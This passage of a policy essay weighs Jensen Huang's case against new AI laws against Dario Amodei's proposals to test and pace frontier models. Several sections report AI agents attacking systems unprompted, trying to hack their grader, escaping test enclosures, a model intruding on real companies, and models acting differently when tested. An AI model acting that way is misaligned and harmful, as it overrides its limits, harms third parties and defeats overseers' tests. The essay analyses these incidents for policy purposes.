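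Preemption also fits poorly with the rest of his argument, because many of the existing regulators he relies on are state agencies. States issue some of the licences that Dally listed for the Senate (those for drivers, doctors, engineers and lawyers), and they charter many banks. If a state medical board required a doctor to check every answer from a hospital's chatbot, that would be the kind of application-level regulation by an existing authority that Huang recommends, but a broad preemption law might abolish it. He could avoid the conflict by limiting preemption to rules on models and leaving professional licensing to the states, but he hasn't publicly made that distinction.

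On 11 December 2025 Trump issued an executive order favouring a federal standard, the approach that Webull said Huang thinks is right. But an executive order can't repeal a state law. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, and Congress had left preemption out of the defence bill too.

At CSIS in December 2025, Huang warned against describing AI like something from a science fiction film. Dally had given a similar warning in 2023, arguing that the fears were false. Huang's new objection was that they were harmful. He said about 80% of people in China expect AI to do more good than harm, while in the United States it is the other way around, and he thought the country that applied the technology first and most widely would win the industrial revolution.

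### Some regulation, but not too early

On 9 April 2026 Huang appeared at Stanford with Ro Khanna, the Democratic congressman for part of Silicon Valley. "We just have to be mindful about premature regulation," Huang said, according to Stanford University's *Political and industry leaders explore AI’s future* (2026). He thought it would be a pity if Americans feared AI so much that they regulated it out of industry and slowed themselves down. Khanna answered that other industries do well under regulation and that well-crafted rules could make American AI "the safest, the best, the least violating of privacy".

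Delaying a detailed rule until somebody understands the problem is sensible, because a bad rule can last for decades. But a warning against premature regulation is hard to act on unless the speaker says what would make regulation timely.

Two months later Huang seemed more open to rules. Boak (2026) wrote in *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump* that Huang saw a need for some government regulation and safety standards for AI. The wording is Boak's, so it isn't clear which standards Huang had in mind or whether he wanted the law to enforce them.

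Days earlier, Anthropic had shut off all public access to its latest models because of export controls the Trump administration had placed on them. Trump had also signed an order under which the government would screen new models before release if their developers volunteered. Huang said national security should always be the top concern, but that the government must be "very specific about the risk" before it sets export controls. This was far milder than Nvidia's attack on Biden's rule, perhaps because the controls applied to a customer's models and not to Nvidia's chips, or because Huang is close to Trump. Nvidia had given Congress the same principle a year before, that the government should name the problem and then write a narrow rule for it.

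In July 2026 Nvidia joined Microsoft, Meta and others in signing an open letter against "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026). The administration was considering a ban on Chinese models at the time. Huang promoted the letter in his first post on X and wrote that the world needs both open and closed frontier models. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models, because companies that run them themselves usually don't design their own chips and have to buy them.

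Huang's own position has changed mostly in emphasis. In June 2026 he again called for new social norms, as he had in Stockholm in January 2023, and again allowed for standards and some law. In between, he stressed the role of existing agencies when people proposed a new one, and the cost of regulation when states began to write their own rules.

Nvidia's position has changed more. In 2023 its chief scientist, Bill Dally, supported licences for high-risk AI services and said frontier models needed special care, defining them as models that vastly exceeded anything that existed when he testified. The company's head of government affairs saw a natural role for regulators in making very large models safe. Nvidia's main policy statements of 2025 and 2026 omit these points, although today's leading models meet Dally's definition.

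## Where Huang and the supporters of frontier regulation disagree

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, starts his detailed case for regulating frontier models from Huang's favourite comparison. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he likened AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if designed or operated badly. He concluded that the law should treat frontier models roughly as the FAA treats aircraft. An outside body would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing. It would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a model's release only because of one of these dangers.

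Amodei used to share Huang's worry about premature regulation. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might well have missed the worst ones. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and serious incidents. He says the risks became clear with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability he thought could endanger banks, infrastructure and national security. His timing is debatable, but unlike Huang, he has said what made regulation timely.

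By September, Amodei wanted to go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons. First, AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Second, in what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the grader that was evaluating them.

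On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. As Parekh summarises it, the law would:

- require a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as at release
- require tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with a power to block internal training as well as releases
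- put outside evaluators inside the labs, with much the same access as employees
- impose a wait before a much stronger model may help build the next one
- block models whose safety and security have not kept up with their abilities.

Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The company has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) notes that Amodei still calls a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, whereas Huang wants a single federal standard.

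### What Huang answered

Huang made his main replies between July and September 2026, before Amodei published the November plan. Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* reports that on 23 July Huang called the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense". He urged policymakers to consult more than "one or two" chief executives and not to restrict AI because of scenarios that have not happened.

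On 14 September, Trump phoned Huang, who was on stage at the All-In Summit, and called fears about AI a hoax. Reports of Huang's response differ. Stanciuc wrote that Huang agreed (*Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit*, 2026). Dina wrote that Huang did not use the word "hoax" himself and said only that apocalyptic predictions were not grounded in science (*Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, 2026). According to The Straits Times, Huang also acknowledged the courage of an Anthropic whistleblower but complained that the panic created a false choice (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks*, 2026).

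The next day he and Amodei both spoke at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce. "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations," Huang said, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*. He advised the industry to "Run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Huxiu's *三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论* (2026) reports his argument that a company that doubts its system should hold it back and fix it, but that the whole industry should not slow down. He also said that the market and product liability law already punish companies for defective products.

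On Huang's view, antitrust law can also stay as it is. Amodei had written that some useful forms of coordination between labs are legally difficult and would need government support, since competition law restricts what rivals may agree to. Huang sees no need for an agreement, because each company can delay its own product.

On 18 September CBS News broadcast part of an interview in which Huang said, "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else." He added that Nvidia would never ship a product before it was ready or deliver anything unsafe, according to the Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. He also said there was zero chance that AI would end the world by 2030.

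No evidence could justify a probability of exactly zero, though Huang may have meant only that the probability is too small to worry about. Either way, he answered a narrower question than the one Amodei raised. Amodei wants a law partly to prevent cyberattacks that would do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage without ending the world.

Dina also reports an earlier remark by Huang that companies should pause or pace their work if they feel out of control. (The headline dates the remark to August, but the article seems to place it at the September summit.) Dina thinks this contradicts what he told CBS. The two remarks are consistent if Huang means that a lab should go at full speed until it feels out of control. In that case, much of his dispute with Amodei is about who decides when to slow down. A lab may not know that it has lost control of a model, or it may suspect so but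 be reluctant to slow down because of a coming launch or share sale. Outside evaluators would help in both cases.

### Aircraft, engines and cars

The FAA approves the design of a new aircraft and separately certifies its engine. The engine's maker has to run it through a 150-hour endurance test, fire birds into it, and release a fan blade at full speed to show that the casing can contain the damage. The aircraft's maker must then show that the engine works safely in that particular aircraft.

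The United States regulates cars differently. NHTSA writes safety standards, and carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet them. The agency does not approve new cars before they go on sale, but it buys and tests some cars, investigates defects, and can order manufacturers to recall and repair vehicles. Amodei included cars in his comparison, but American car law gives him no precedent for approval before release. That law is much closer to the approach Huang described at Dreamforce, in which companies judge their own products and bear the consequences of their mistakes.

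Car safety regulation goes further than what Huang asked for with AI. Carmakers certify their own brakes and airbags, but they do so against detailed federal standards. Congress has passed nothing comparable for frontier models, so a lab that certified its own model would have to decide for itself what counts as safe.

A recall also works only if the manufacturer can reach the product. If a chatbot runs on the lab's own computers, the lab can withdraw it within hours, far faster than a carmaker can replace a million brakes. But nobody can recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded. The car system therefore works worst for open models, which Nvidia promotes.

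The FAA certifies engines as well as finished aircraft. Many aircraft use the same engine, and a flaw in its design could endanger all of them. This applies at least as strongly to a general-purpose model that thousands of companies build into their products. It is a reason to regulate the model itself, although a defender of Huang might say that the model is only a component, like an engine, and that regulators should concentrate on the finished product.

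The comparison with an engine is limited, though, because a general-purpose model has many uses and millions of people use one directly. The FAA can specify in advance what an engine must withstand because it has a single use, and it flies only as part of an aircraft. Amodei deals with the range of uses by testing for only four dangers, which seems manageable. This would leave the hospital chatbot's painkiller mistake to the health regulators, who are better at finding it anyway.

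Certification can also fail. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf, and it certified the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight software could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Boeing already knew about redundancy, so someone has to make sure engineers apply the principles they know. Amodei would let private organisations test models under government inspection, but he would have to prevent them from becoming as dependent on the labs as the FAA was on Boeing.

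Huang's other safeguard, product liability, takes effect after the harm. A court must be able to trace the damage to the company, and the company must be able to pay for it. This is reasonable for a faulty car or a bad answer about blood thinners, but much less adequate for a biological attack. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability, according to a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He would not let a company escape a lawsuit by showing it had complied with the new law.

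### Flaws that many copies share

Backup layers help much less when one cause can disable all of them, as the arithmetic of the three flight computers showed. The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident suggests that something similar can happen with AI agents. According to Amodei, the agents behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", and some sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Unlike flight computers, such agents may also help each other to go wrong. If engineers had relied on some of them to restrain the others, all the restraints might have failed at once.

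Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and be very hard to remove. This is a forecast, and the incident itself injured nobody and did little economic damage, but it is still evidence against a scheme with no separate category for an AI with the wrong goal.

Huang's methods deal with part of the problem. The Free Press Journal reports that Google's Gemini unexpectedly gained internet access during a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of three real companies. Google said that the model stopped each intrusion once it detected that the systems were real, and that this was not misalignment, meaning an AI pursuing something its makers did not intend. On that account, the fault was in the test environment and was much like a broken part. A better-built test environment would have prevented the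 intrusions, and might have contained OpenAI's agents as well.

But an enclosure is one more layer of protection, and capable hackers are good at finding holes in those. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at Dreamforce that his company's agents escaping their enclosure had been a wake-up call, Huxiu reported. Test results are also weaker evidence for AI than for brakes, because some models show signs of detecting that they are being tested and may behave differently in real use.

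A hospital can add a second program and a pharmacist to its chatbot, as Huang recommends, but it can't easily find out whether the two programs share the same flaws, because it doesn't know how the labs trained them. The labs know more, and evaluators working inside them would too. This is a good argument for some regulation of the models themselves, even if most accidents turn out to be ordinary.

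### Harm before anyone builds a product

Bill Dally claims that an AI can affect only what its outputs are connected to, which implies that regulators should monitor those connections. The Gemini intrusions don't fit this approach well. The model needed an internet connection to reach the three companies, as Dally would expect, but it gained that connection unexpectedly. It was also being tested at the time, not used in a product that a sector regulator oversees.

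A harder case for Dally would involve no internet connection. An unreleased model that a lab is testing on mathematics might find a weakness in the cryptography that protects online banking. The knowledge itself would be dangerous, and a researcher could get it by reading the output. A sector regulator would have no product to inspect, because no hospital, bank or airline would have built anything on the model. A law that required tests only before release might come too late. Amodei's requirement of a risk assessment before internal use is aimed at this stage.

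Huang's side can fairly reply that a weakness in cryptography harms nobody until someone exploits it, and that a responsible lab would warn the government and keep the method secret even if no law required it. If the weakness were only in older cryptography, users could switch to the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. And if the lab had never built the model, a hostile state might find the same weakness with its own model and keep it secret.

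Still, the lab alone would decide whom to tell and when, and some labs may be less careful than others. The reply shows that a lab could handle such a discovery well, but it gives no one outside the lab a way to make sure that it does.

Anthropic's work on its own security gives more support to Huang's claim that AI can help defenders fix vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them. According to Parekh, the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and its models found many of them.

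But Anthropic used its own models, not the swarms of cheap open-source models that Huang favours. Amodei also says the delay in training helped the company find and fix the issues, according to The Straits Times. The same example therefore supports slowing down, at least for a lab whose staff would otherwise have been working on the next model.

Defenders can repair some flaws much faster than others. A company can often fix a bug in its own software within days, but a large organisation may need years to find and replace old cryptography across its systems. Attackers can also copy encrypted messages now and read them once there is a way to break the encryption. Faster AI helps defence most when the repair is also quick. When the repair is slow, a few months' warning may help defenders more than a better model.

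### Speed, and who gains from it

Huang's 2023 rule was that developers should test each new version and not let an AI change itself after release. In automated AI research, the AI writes code and runs experiments for a separate, later model, which people can still test before anyone uses it. A lab could therefore follow Huang's rule exactly and still let AI do nearly all the work of building the successor. But the rule was meant to ensure that nobody relied on a system that had changed since its last test, and this gets harder as the changes come faster.

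AI models are improving faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had in 2021–2025. According to The Straits Times, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Amodei says that AI can't yet build its successors without human intervention and understanding, but may soon be able to.

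Amodei's proposed wait would slow this process, and a wait of fixed length would slow it proportionally more if progress became much faster than it is today. For illustration, suppose a lab produces a new generation every 180 days. A 14-day wait would lengthen that cycle by at most 8%, and a 90-day wait by at most half. If AI research cut the cycle to 30 days, the 14-day wait could lengthen it by nearly half, and the 90-day wait could make it four times as long. These are upper limits, because researchers can keep using the older model while they wait.

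Some critics think 14 days is far too little. By the arithmetic above, the total delay over six generations would be at most 84 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) concluded that slowing to 85 km/h would have been a better comparison.

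Anthropic's version of the wait is compatible with Huang's argument that safety requires technology. During the 14 days, the company may use the new model for safety and security work, but not for research that makes later models more capable. If Huang is right that better AI makes AI safer, safety researchers get to use the best tool available two weeks before capabilities researchers do. The two kinds of research will be hard to separate, since a method that makes a model check its answers more carefully may also make it more capable in general.

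Huang has also questioned the motives of people who want to slow down. He said that some companies want favourable regulations and, according to *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* (Hsiao, 2026), suggested that alarm over AI's cyber risks also serves as a sales pitch. A company that warns that its model is dangerously good at hacking is also advertising the model's abilities.

People who don't sell chips can also be suspicious of Amodei's call for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made that call. A slowdown might well appeal to the leading company as a way to keep its lead. But Karpf drew a different conclusion from Huang's. He doubts that the industry should police itself, because he thinks that regulation shapes what companies find profitable and that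 an unregulated race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes.

The details of Amodei's plan only partly support the suspicion. The plan would apply to companies at or near the frontier, so it would exempt a start-up that builds medical software on another company's model. A new company trying to catch up with Anthropic would be covered, and might find the tests and evaluators hard to afford. But Anthropic has delayed its own training, and Amodei described six weeks as "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic chose 14 days rather than the 60 to 90 he recommends for everyone, which suggests that commercial pressure influences it too.

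Nvidia's interest in selling chips is at least as obvious. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of boosting Nvidia's profits by putting national security at risk (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). But her accusation was about chips reaching China, and even if it were entirely true, we would learn little from it about model testing.

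Both men may sincerely believe what suits their companies. Their interests are a good reason not to take Huang's word that a product is safe, or Anthropic's word that a rival's product is dangerous. But we can't infer from those interests whether copies of a model share a flaw, or whether a lab's test enclosure will hold. Evaluators with access to the models could investigate both questions, provided the labs did not choose the evaluators or control their pay.
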